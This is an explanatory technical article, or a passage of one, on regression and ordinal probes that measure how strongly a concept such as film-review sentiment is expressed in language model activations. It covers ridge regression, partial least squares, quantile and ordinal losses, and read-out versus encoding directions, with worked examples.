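# Regression and ordinal probes for the intensity of a concept in neural network activations

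## What an intensity probe reads

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the activations of a neural network, whose own weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. Most probes answer yes or no or pick a category, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a film review is favourable. An intensity probe predicts a graded property, such as how favourable the review is, how toxic a comment is, how formal a letter is, or what year the person named in a text was born.

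Some researchers use an intensity probe to measure how strongly a text expresses a concept with little compute. Others want to learn how the network stores differences of degree. In both cases, it is unclear whether the probe's score works as a scale or mainly sorts inputs into groups and gives each group a typical value.

### From a text to one vector

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, and each vector typically holds several thousand numbers, according to Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP) transforms each position on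 its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The activation at layer 20 and position 57 is the total for the 57th token after 20 layers. A 200-token review in a 32-layer model produces 6,400 of these activation vectors, and a probe usually needs one per review.

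The common shortcut is to use the last token's activation at one chosen layer. Most current language models use causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole review. Mean pooling instead averages the activation vectors of all tokens, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate across all tokens.

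Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), a study of sentiment in LLaMA models, warns that the last token may miss sentiment from earlier in the text. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. The gap was wider (0.042 to 0.113) on six concepts of medium difficulty, including film-review sentiment. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage for mean pooling on sentiment, 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Max pooling did worse than the last token in every case in that study, but Hazenoot and colleagues found it the best choice for two of their three topics.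 No rule was best in every case. All these figures are for detecting whether a concept is present, and pooling may matter more for measuring its degree.

### From labelled reviews to held-out predictions

Film reviews with one to five stars are a convenient example. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) studied how to infer such ratings from a review's text, long before large language models existed.

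Suppose a researcher has 5,000 reviews with their ratings. She first deletes phrases such as "four out of five", as Pang and Lee did, because a probe could otherwise pick up the printed rating. She runs each text through the frozen model and saves the last token's activation at layer 20. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the result is a table of 5,000 rows and 4,096 columns, with a rating beside each row. These ratings are the target scores. She locks away 1,000 reviews as a test set and uses the other 4,000 to find a weight vector w and a constant b that bring

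ŷ = w · h + b

as close as possible to the ratings. Here h is the review's activation, and the dot product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The vector w is the read-out direction. Researchers often fit it by ridge regression, a least-squares method with a penalty on large weights. Only after settling the layer, the pooling rule and the penalty on the training reviews does she compute ŷ for the 1,000 test reviews and compare the predictions with the true stars.

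The order of these steps matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise much of its training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Tuning even one number on the test set inflates the result. When Hazenoot and colleagues chose the decision threshold of one of their methods on the test sentences, its accuracy rose by 0.013 on average and by 0.038 in the worst case. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which involves refitting the probe on the same inputs with random labels and measuring how far the real result exceeds this baseline.

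A good test result shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the ratings. If the result is poor, the activations may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present at all, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder it takes. A linear probe tests only the second.

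### Categories, ordered levels and measured quantities

The standard for a good prediction depends on the kind of target. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes categorical, ordinal and numerical labels. A film's genre is categorical, since "western" is neither more nor less than "comedy". Ordinal labels have an order but no distance between them. Numerical labels also have distances, so one gap can be twice as large as another. Examples include a film's release year and the latitudes and death years that Gurnee and Tegmark used as targets.

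Star ratings are safer to treat as ordered levels than as numbers. Pang and Lee observe that three stars is closer to four than to one, but the step from one star to two may not equal the step from four to five. Critics also use stars differently. Pang and Lee quote the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which always counted 2.5 stars out of four from Roger Ebert as negative but could count two stars out of five from Eric Lurio as positive.

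The text limits how fine a scale can be. Pang and Lee read pairs of reviews by the same critic with the ratings removed and judged which was more positive, or whether they were equal. They were right every time when the ratings were at least three half-stars apart, 83% of the time at two half-stars and 69% at one. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. A probe that confuses neighbouring ratings may therefore do about as well as a careful reader.

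A researcher can ignore these complications and treat the star ratings as plain numbers, or train the probe with an ordinal loss, which uses the order of the levels without fixing the distances between them.

### Confidence in a label and intensity

Many datasets carry only yes/no labels, and it is tempting to train a classifier on them and treat its output as a degree. A logistic probe computes the same weighted sum, s = w · h + b, and converts it into a probability:

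p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This p estimates the chance that the label is "positive". Suppose reviews with four or five stars count as positive and those with one or two as negative. The training loss for a positive review is −log p, which falls as p approaches 1, whether the review has four stars or five. The loss therefore doesn't reward scoring five-star reviews higher than four-star ones.

A classifier's confidence that a review is positive can differ from the strength of the review's sentiment. Suppose a reviewer writes, "A pleasant film. I quite enjoyed it and would watch it again on a rainy afternoon." The praise is mild but clear, and a good classifier might well give a probability of 0.98 that the review is positive. A review that calls the first hour a masterpiece and the second unwatchable might get 0.55, though its sentiment is much stronger. Pang and Lee make the same distinction with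 the example of a referee who is very confident that a conference paper is mediocre.

There is still some reason to expect a classifier's score to follow intensity. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues explain, the projection of an activation onto a concept's direction approximately measures the concept's strength. Confidence and intensity also tend to rise together in human judgement. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had three annotators judge whether 700 sentences were emotional, how strong the emotion was and how sure they felt. On the 304 sentences that all three called emotional, the rank correlation between strength and certainty was 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64 for the three annotators. Nobody combined the highest intensity with the lowest confidence, but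 the annotators rated some sentences, such as "You have such an interesting life", as weak in emotion with complete certainty. Troiano and colleagues ask whether models of emotional intensity actually predict people's confidence. Graded labels therefore do not fully remove the problem, since the ratings themselves may mix intensity with confidence.

There is only weak evidence that a classifier's probability can be read as intensity. *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) suggests that the output of a yes/no classifier for emotional content might indicate how intense that content is. In over 94% of test cases, the probability of "not emotional" was between 85% and 99% for easy non-emotional posts and between 40% and 60% for difficult ones. But a difficult post is one whose label is in doubt, so a probability that reflected only confidence would show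 the same pattern.

In a better test, Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on yes/no labels for environmental, social and governance content in financial texts, then scored artificial paragraphs in which k of ten sentences concerned the topic. With mean pooling, the rank correlation between score and k ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across models and topics. With whichever pooling rule had classified single sentences best, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.89. Mean pooling does better partly because a linear probe's score for an average of vectors equals the average of its scores for each vector, so more tokens on the topic raise the score. The test varies how much of a paragraph concerns the topic, so it doesn't show whether the probes can measure how strongly a single sentence expresses it. Hazenoot and colleagues say that validation against human-graded labels still needs to be done.

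### Three meanings of "the model represents degree"

When a probe for star ratings does well, a researcher may conclude that the model represents how positive a review is. That conclusion can mean any of three things:

- **Separation.** The activations of negative and positive reviews lie apart along the read-out direction.
- **Order.** Within each group the scores also rise with the rating, so that five-star reviews score above four-star reviews and two-star above one-star.
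- **Spacing.** Distances between scores are proportionate to distances between ratings. This claim needs a target with real distances, and for stars it has a clear meaning only if one assumes that all steps are equal.

Separation alone can produce an impressive result. The table gives invented scores from three probes for the same eight reviews, with two reviews at each of four ratings.

| Stars | Probe A: separation only | Probe B: separation and order | Probe C: spacing as well |
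|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.3, 1.4 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.7 | 1.9, 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.4, 4.6 | 4.3, 4.4 | 3.9, 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.4, 4.6 | 4.6, 4.7 | 4.9, 5.1 |
| Correlation, all eight reviews | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Correlation within groups | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Probe A gives one-star and two-star reviews identical scores, and does the same for four and five stars, so its scores only separate negative reviews from positive ones. Yet they correlate with the ratings at 0.95, and the probe's R², the share of the variation in ratings that its predictions account for, is 0.90. Its weakness appears only after subtracting each group's average from both scores and ratings, which leaves a correlation of zero. Probe B orders the reviews correctly but compresses the differences within each group. Its scores rise by 0.3 points per star within a group, compared with 1.35 points per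 star between two and four stars.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe for a measured quantity could fail in the same way as Probe A. Suppose a model has a separate yes/no feature for each country. A probe for latitude could multiply each feature by its country's latitude and add up the results. It would then place every city at the centre of its country. The predictions would look like a rough map of the world, even though the model stored only country membership and the probe had learned the geography from its training labels.

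In real data too, a probe can recover the order of values better than their spacing. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on a growing number of the activations' main directions of variation, the rank correlation of the predictions rose much faster than R². They take this to mean that the model represents space and time explicitly, but that the probe needs more parameters to convert the model's coordinates into literal degrees or dates.

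### Decodable information may go unused

All three claims concern what a probe can extract, and they don't establish whether the model relies on the same information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats probing as a measure of what information is available, not of its causal use.

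Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the gap with a numeric target. They trained an image model to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. The model treats each image patch as a token and produces its answer from an additional special token. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing an object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet swapping a single object's activation could change the answer from one to two. The experiment shows that a probe's accuracy can overstate or understate what a model uses. It does not show how common such mismatches are in language models, because the images were artificial and the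 model was small.

For the film reviews, a researcher could remove the component of each activation along the read-out direction and check whether the model still summarises the reviews in the same tone. A change in tone would suggest that the model uses the information, provided the removal damaged nothing else. If the tone stayed the same, the model might still use the information, since Barez and colleagues point out that it may be stored redundantly elsewhere. This experiment is unnecessary for estimating star ratings, but it is needed to explain the model's behaviour by its representation of degree.

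## Probes trained to predict a number

The simplest intensity probe treats its target scores as plain numbers, whether they are years, populations or star ratings. Ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error, is often a poor way to fit such a probe because activations have so many dimensions. In the film example, the researcher has 4,000 training reviews and 4,096 numbers per activation. Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization* that when weights outnumber examples, infinitely many weight vectors can reproduce the training ratings exactly. These vectors can give very different predictions for a new review. The penalty in ridge regression leaves a single solution.

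### Ridge regression step by step

The researcher first centres and scales the activations. For each coordinate j she computes the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j over the training reviews, and replaces the raw value h_j with

x_j = (h_j − μ_j) / σ_j

She also subtracts the average training rating from every rating. Scaling matters because a coordinate with tiny values needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty falls hardest on large weights. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit yes/no probes with the same preparation and add that scaling keeps a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of penalty. They compute the means and standard deviations from the training data only and apply them unchanged to the other examples. If the researcher computed them on all 5,000 reviews, information about the test set would leak into the fit.

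She then looks for the weights that minimise

L(w) = Σ_i (y_i − w · x_i)² + λ Σ_j w_j²

The first sum is the squared error over the training reviews, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant b is absent because centring removes the need for it. Penalising b would make little sense, because it would pull the predictions towards zero stars instead of the average rating.

Let X be the table of scaled activations, with one row per review, and y the list of centred ratings. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

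(XᵀX + λI) w = Xᵀy, so w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula adds λ to the diagonal. Without λ the inverse would not exist. After centring, 4,000 reviews can vary in at most 3,999 directions, so at least 97 of the 4,096 directions contain no variation and the training data cannot determine their weights. Hastie shows that the ridge solution is a weighted sum of the training activations, so it gives those directions no weight. This also reduces computation when there are few labels. With 500 reviews, the researcher can solve a system of 500 equations instead of 4,096.

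To use the probe on raw activations, she divides each weight by σ_j and adjusts the constant:

ŷ = ȳ + Σ_j (w_j / σ_j)(h_j − μ_j)

where ȳ is the average training rating.

### What the penalty does to each direction of variation

The effect of λ is easiest to see along the principal components of the training activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each component, let s² be the sum of the squared positions of the training reviews along it. Ordinary least squares builds its predictions from one contribution per component, and ridge multiplies each contribution by

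s² / (s² + λ)

With λ = 10, a component with s² = 100 keeps 100/110, or 0.91, of its contribution, while one with s² = 1 keeps 1/11, or 0.09.

This is useful because the data give a poor estimate of the weak component's weight. If the ratings contain random error with variance v, the variance of the ordinary least-squares weight is v/s², which is 0.01v for the strong component and v for the weak one. Under ridge the variance is v·s²/(s² + λ)², which happens to be 0.0083v for both. Ridge shrinks the strong component's weight by 9% and reduces its variance slightly, while it shrinks the weak component's weight by 91% and reduces its variance by a factor of 121.

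When dimensions outnumber examples, there are usually many weak components, and ordinary least squares uses them to fit the random errors in the ratings. The problem can also occur when examples outnumber dimensions. In a simulation with 100 examples and 54 predictors, Hastie found that the ordinary least squares coefficients were unbiased but "wild", while a well-chosen penalty brought them much closer to the true values and improved the predictions.

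The penalty shrinks each component according to its variance, regardless of its relevance to the target. Suppose that favourable and unfavourable reviews differ along the strong component, while four-star and five-star reviews differ only along the weak one. A ridge probe with λ = 10 would keep 91% of the gap between the groups and 9% of the gap within them. Its scores would mostly sort the reviews into two groups, even though the activations contained the finer scale. More data would help, because s² grows with the number of reviews. With a hundred times as many reviews, the weak component would have s² = 100 and keep 91% of its contribution at the same λ. A researcher who finds compressed scores should therefore try a smaller penalty or a larger training set before concluding anything about the model.

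### Choosing the penalty

The usual way to choose λ is K-fold cross-validation, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes for ridge regression. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) gives five or ten as the typical number of folds. With five, the researcher divides her 4,000 training reviews into blocks of 800. For each candidate λ, she fits a probe on four blocks and predicts the fifth, repeating until each block has been held out once. Each time, she recomputes the means and standard deviations from the four fitting blocks. She then picks the λ with the lowest average error and refits on all 4,000 reviews. The candidates usually span several orders of magnitude, such as 13 values from 0.001 to 1,000.

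Using a single review as each block looks expensive, since it seems to require 4,000 fits per candidate. Ridge regression has a shortcut. The error on a left-out review equals its ordinary training error divided by 1 − H_ii, where H_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of

H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and measures how strongly a review's own rating influences its prediction. One fit per λ is enough. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that this procedure does as well as the best possible penalty when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow large together. The proof assumes features that vary equally in every direction, which activations do not. Reviews with extreme activations and few neighbours also deserve a look, because the fit tends to pass close to them.

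Penalties from different papers are often not comparable, because some programs sum the errors and others average them. Gao and colleagues average them, so when they refit on the combined training and validation data, they multiply the chosen λ by the training set's share of that data (0.8 in their split) to keep the same balance between error and penalty. The summed loss above doesn't require this correction.

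Tuning has a measurable benefit, at least for yes/no concepts. Across six language models and six datasets, Gao and colleagues compared their tuned probe with one whose penalty they fixed in advance. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average over layers. It also made the direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and refitted, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.)

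### Partial least squares

Ridge regression uses all the components and shrinks them. Another approach is to compress each activation to a few numbers and regress on those. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions in which the activations vary most, but it ignores the targets, so those directions may reflect a review's length or topic more than its rating. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, therefore chose partial least squares (PLS), which uses the targets to find the directions.

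PLS first looks for the unit-length direction w along which the activations have the greatest covariance with the target. Covariance is the product of three quantities: the correlation, the standard deviation of the activations along w, and the standard deviation of the target. A direction scores well if the activations both vary along it and track the target. With centred data, the standard algorithm for a single target runs as follows:

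1. Compute w = Xᵀy and scale it to length one.
2. Compute each example's position along it, t = Xw.
3. Regress the target on t, which gives the coefficient c = (t · y)/(t · t), and regress each column of X on t in the same way.
4. Subtract from X and y the parts that t explains, and return to step 1 with what is left.

After k rounds, the prediction is the sum of the k scores t, each multiplied by its coefficient c. This is still a weighted sum of the original activations, so PLS also produces a single read-out direction. The setting to choose by cross-validation is now the number of components k instead of λ.

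Suppose, for example, that the activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, A with a standard deviation of 10 and B with a standard deviation of 2. The target has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates at 0.1 with A and 0.8 with B. The first PCA component would be A. The target's covariances are 1.0 with A and 1.6 with B, so the first PLS direction leans towards B but still gives A substantial weight. Ordinary least squares divides each covariance by that direction's variance, which gives weights of 0.01 for A and 0.4 for B. A one-component PLS probe therefore favours high-variance directions, much as a strongly penalised ridge probe does, and further components correct for this.

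PLS is preferable for finding how many dimensions are needed to recover a property. Heinzerling and Inui fitted it to 5,120-dimensional activations for 1,000 entities per property, such as people with known birth years, and recorded the fit as the number of components, k, grew. A handful of components was enough for most properties. If only prediction accuracy matters, ridge is simpler, and there is no general reason to expect PLS to be more accurate.

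### Support vector and quantile regression

Ridge and PLS both rest on squared error, which gives large misses a great deal of influence. A review whose rating someone entered as one star instead of five can pull the weights more than dozens of reviews with small errors. Support vector regression limits this by minimising

½ Σ_j w_j² + C Σ_i max(0, |y_i − ŷ_i| − ε)

Errors smaller than ε add nothing to the loss, and beyond ε the loss rises linearly. A larger constant C puts more emphasis on the errors and less on keeping the weights small, so increasing C has the opposite effect to increasing λ. Only examples whose errors reach or exceed ε affect the solution.

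Pang and Lee found that ratings half a star apart are hard to distinguish, so a researcher predicting star ratings might set the tolerance ε to half a star so that the probe need not fit differences that small. The method suits targets with a known margin of error or occasional gross mistakes, but it has no closed-form solution and has two settings to tune instead of one.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, used linear support vector probes to predict attributes of chemical elements, such as atomic number, from the activations of Llama models. They scored the probes by R² under five-fold cross-validation. R² measures squared error, which these probes do not minimise, so the scores may understate what a ridge probe would achieve on the same activations. In a design like theirs, with 11 differently worded prompts per element,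 all the prompts for an element should go into the same fold. Otherwise a probe can succeed on a test prompt by recognising an element it saw in training.

Quantile regression changes what the probe predicts. A squared-error probe aims at the average target for a given activation. A quantile probe aims at the value below which a chosen share α of the targets falls. If u is the target minus the prediction, its loss is

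α·u if u is positive, and (1 − α)·|u| if u is negative

With α = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for predicting one star too low and 0.1 for predicting one star too high. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 0.9 for each target above the prediction and increases it at a rate of 0.1 for each target below. These effects cancel when nine times as many targets lie below the prediction as above it, so the loss is lowest at the 90% quantile.

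The table compares the losses for four errors, measured in stars.

| Target minus prediction | Squared error | Support vector loss, ε = 0.5 | Quantile loss, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| +3 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| −3 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Predicting quantiles is worth the extra effort when the text leaves the target uncertain. Suppose ten reviews have nearly identical activations, but six have five stars and four have one. The best squared-error prediction is 3.4, which none of them received and which could also describe a lukewarm review. A 10% quantile of one and a 90% quantile of five would show that either extreme is plausible.

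Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, trained probes of this kind to predict from a sentence's opening words how positive the whole sentence would be. The probes predicted ten quantiles, from 5% to 95%, and were trained with a loss smoothed very slightly near zero. They have a hidden layer of 100 units, so their success does not show that a linear read-out would be enough. A linear quantile probe is possible, but it needs a separate read-out direction for each quantile, and these directions can differ.

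### Transforming the target

Some targets, with populations as the standard example, need a change of scale before any of these methods works well. When Heinzerling and Inui edited a model's activations along a direction for population, its answers for the German town of Zittau ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion. If a probe were trained on raw populations with squared error, nearly all of its loss would come from the largest places. Overestimating a country of one billion people by 10% gives an error of 100 million, while overestimating a town of 20,000 tenfold gives an error of only 180,000. After squaring, the country's error is about 300,000 times as large as the town's.

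Taking logarithms to base ten turns ratios into differences. The range from 12,000 to 7.5 billion becomes 4.1 to 9.9, the 10% error becomes 0.04, and the tenfold error becomes 1. The fit now depends on relative errors, which is how people usually judge a guess at a population.

A linear probe for raw population tests whether each additional person moves the activation by the same amount, while a probe for the logarithm tests whether each doubling does. A higher R² on the log scale does not show which description is right, because the improvement may come only from reducing the influence of a few enormous values. Predictions converted back from the log scale also do not estimate the average population. If a place is equally likely to have 10,000 or one million inhabitants, the average base-10 logarithm is 5, which converts back to 100,000, while the average population is 505,000.

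Other targets call for other changes:

- **Bounded scores.** A linear probe can predict 5.6 stars. Gagne and Dayan passed their probes' outputs through a squashing function that keeps them within the range of the target. For a proportion, such as the share of raters who call a comment toxic, a researcher can instead train on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), after nudging values of exactly 0 or 1 inwards.
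- **Angles.** Longitudes of 179° and −179° are two degrees apart on the globe but 358 apart as numbers. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle removes the break.
- **Residuals.** If a nuisance variable such as text length predicts the target, the researcher can first regress the target on that variable and train the probe on what is left.

Changing only the target's units, for instance from stars to half-stars, rescales a ridge probe's weights in proportion and has no other effect. The change can affect a support vector regression probe more substantially, because ε is in the target's units.

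### The read-out direction and the encoding direction

All these probes produce a weight vector, and it is tempting to read it as the direction in which the concept moves the activations. The two can differ considerably. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made the point about recordings of brain activity, with an example that carries over directly. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

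h1 = signal + noise
h2 = the same noise

The best weights are (1, −1), because h1 − h2 equals the signal. But the encoding direction, along which the concept moves activations, is (1, 0), because a change in the signal moves only h1. Although h2 contains no information about the concept, its weight is as large in magnitude as that of h1 because subtracting h2 cancels the noise.

The "noise" here is anything that varies independently of the concept, and it may well be another concept. For the film reviews, h1 might mix sentiment with formality while h2 reflects formality alone. A weight that cancels noise is not always negative. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, a channel whose own correlation with the label was only 0.04 received twice the weight of the informative channel, with the same sign, and raised the overall correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding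 Models* (2018) suggests interpreting a decoder's accuracy but not its weights.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from one direction to the other. For a probe with a single output ŷ, the encoding direction is

a = Cov(h, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The formula measures how each coordinate varies with the probe's score. In the two-coordinate case, h1 varies with the signal and h2 does not, so the formula returns (1, 0). With ordinary least squares, using the target itself in place of ŷ gives the same direction. PLS computes this covariance with the target in its first step. The formula assumes that everything else in the activations is uncorrelated with the score. If favourable reviews in the training set tend to be longer, the estimated direction will include some of the effect of length.

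Ridge regression falls between the two. In this example, the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 9. The table gives the direction of the ridge weights as the penalty λ grows. The coordinates are not rescaled, and λ is expressed per training example.

| λ per example | Direction of weights | Correlation of score with signal | Cosine similarity to encoding direction |
|---|---|---|---|
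| 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (1, −0.90) | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 10 | (1, −0.47) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 100 | (1, −0.08) | 0.34 | 1.00 |

A larger penalty turns the weights towards the encoding direction and makes the read-out worse, because it cancels less of the noise. In general, as λ grows, the ridge direction approaches Xᵀy, the covariance of the activations with the target. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) helps explain this. Subtraction cannot cancel noise that is independent in every coordinate, and adding such noise to the inputs has the same effect as a ridge penalty. A penalised probe therefore subtracts less of h2, as it would if h2 were an unreliable copy of the noise.

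Experiments on image networks show the same trade-off. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image's activations with and without the concept to find the true encoding direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the covariance formula came closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights did, while the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. For yes/no labels, the covariance formula reduces to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Gao and colleagues tested that difference as a read-out in language models and found it 7.2 percentage points less accurate, on average over layers, than their tuned probe. Both studies used yes/no concepts, so how large the gap is for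 graded targets remains unknown.

The distinction matters most for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. In the two-coordinate example, adding (1, −1) raises h1 by one and lowers h2 by one, which is equivalent to raising the signal by two units and lowering the noise by one. If the noise is formality, steering towards praise with this vector would also make the text less formal. Adding (1, 0) raises the signal by one unit and leaves the noise unchanged.

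### Ridge and ordinary regression on molecules

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, compared penalised and unpenalised probes on a network they could also steer. They trained the network to compress a molecule, written as a string of symbols, into 256 numbers and to reconstruct the string from them. They then froze the network and fitted linear probes for 14 chemical properties, including weight, number of rings and solubility in fat. They also fitted probes to residual targets, the part of a property that the string's length and symbol counts could not predict.

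Ridge regression predicted every property better than ordinary regression. The average R² rose from 0.707 to 0.741 on the raw targets and from 0.564 to 0.625 on the residuals. R² improved most for the number of rotatable bonds, from 0.691 to 0.764 on the raw targets and from 0.475 to 0.596 on the residuals.

The penalty probably doesn't explain these gains. The training set had 635,522 molecules for 256 dimensions, so ordinary regression was unlikely to overfit much. After scaling, a component of average variance has s² of about 635,522, so it would keep 99.8% of its contribution even at λ = 1,000, the largest penalty in the grid that Elabid and colleagues list. Only components with far less variance than average would shrink noticeably. Some other difference between the two sets of fits may be responsible, and the comparison is weak evidence about how much ridge helps when labelled examples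 are scarce.

Despite the lower R², Elabid and colleagues used the ordinary regression weights for steering. They reason that the penalty "may shrink or rotate" the vector, which does not harm prediction but changes the direction along which they move the molecules. Shrinkage has no effect here because they rescale every direction to length one before using it. Rotation does have an effect, but the two-coordinate example shows that it may bring the weights closer to the encoding direction. The unpenalised vector is the one that best cancels noise in the training data, which need not be the direction in which a property moves the activations.

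Elabid and colleagues tested the steering by moving 50 molecules along each direction in 100 steps, reconstructing a molecule at every step and computing its properties. Six properties, including solubility in fat and polar surface area, rose fairly steadily. The team did not report the same test with the ridge directions, so only the geometric argument supports their preference for ordinary regression. In an earlier version of the network, a linear probe predicted solubility in fat with an R² of 0.67, but the reconstructed molecules often stayed the same over many steps and then changed abruptly.

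## Probes trained on ordered levels and comparisons

The losses used so far measure errors as distances between numbers, but star ratings and school grades only give an order. An ordinal probe uses a single weighted sum, as a linear probe does, and learns the boundaries between levels from the data. Comparisons such as "review A is more positive than review B" are even less demanding for labelers.

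### The cumulative-link model

Suppose that a critic's opinion of a film is a point on a continuous line:

z = w · h + noise

The noise covers everything about the opinion that the probe's score, w · h, misses. The critic has four levels to award and picks one by comparing z with three thresholds, θ1 < θ2 < θ3. Level 1 covers everything up to θ1, level 2 runs from θ1 to θ2, and so on. The rating is therefore at most k exactly when the noise is at most θk − w · h. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, this gives

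P(y ≤ k) = σ(θk − w · h), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This is the cumulative-link model. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2014) mentions normally distributed noise as another common choice.

Take thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 2 and a review with a score of 1:

- P(y ≤ 1) = σ(−2) = 0.12
- P(y ≤ 2) = σ(−0.5) = 0.38
- P(y ≤ 3) = σ(1) = 0.73

Subtracting neighbouring values gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.27 for the four levels. Training adjusts w and the thresholds together to minimise the negative log probability of each review's actual level, usually with a penalty on large weights. This review adds 1.04 to the loss if its actual level is 3, and 2.13 if it is 1.

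To predict a single level, the researcher counts the thresholds below the score and adds one. A score of 1 exceeds the thresholds −1 and 0.5, so the predicted level is 3. This rule picks the median level, which may not be the most probable one. For example, with three levels, thresholds at 0 and 0.5, and a score of 0.25, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44. The rule predicts level 2, which is the least probable level but has the smallest expected distance from the true level.

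The formula has no constant b because it would be redundant. *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (2024) points out that adding the same number to the score and to every threshold leaves the loss unchanged.

The model also assumes that the same direction works for every boundary between levels. Raising the score by one divides the odds of a rating at or below level k by 2.72, for every k. Statisticians call this the proportional-odds assumption. It could fail if, for example, one direction separated bad films from terrible ones and a different direction separated good films from excellent ones. A researcher can check by fitting a separate yes/no probe at each boundary and seeing whether these probes predict held-out reviews much better than the shared direction.

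The learned thresholds are only partial evidence of the true spacing of the levels, because the unit of the score is the size of the noise, which the model assumes is the same everywhere. A wide gap between two thresholds may mean that critics use the level between them for a broad range of opinions, or that the activations are unusually informative in that range, so there is less noise.

### All-threshold and immediate-threshold losses

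Another way to train the same kind of probe is to treat each threshold as a yes/no question: does this review belong above it or below it? Let s = w · h be the score, and let φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the logistic loss, which is close to zero for large positive t and grows almost linearly for negative t. The all-threshold loss for a review with true level y adds up the answers at every threshold:

Σ_(k<y) φ(s − θk) + Σ_(k≥y) φ(θk − s)

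The immediate-threshold loss keeps only the two thresholds that border the true level:

φ(s − θ_(y−1)) + φ(θ_y − s)

The lowest and highest levels have one border each, so one term drops out. The table gives the losses for the same review, with a score of 1 and thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 2.

| True level | Probability | Cumulative-link loss | Immediate-threshold loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
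| 1 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.91 |

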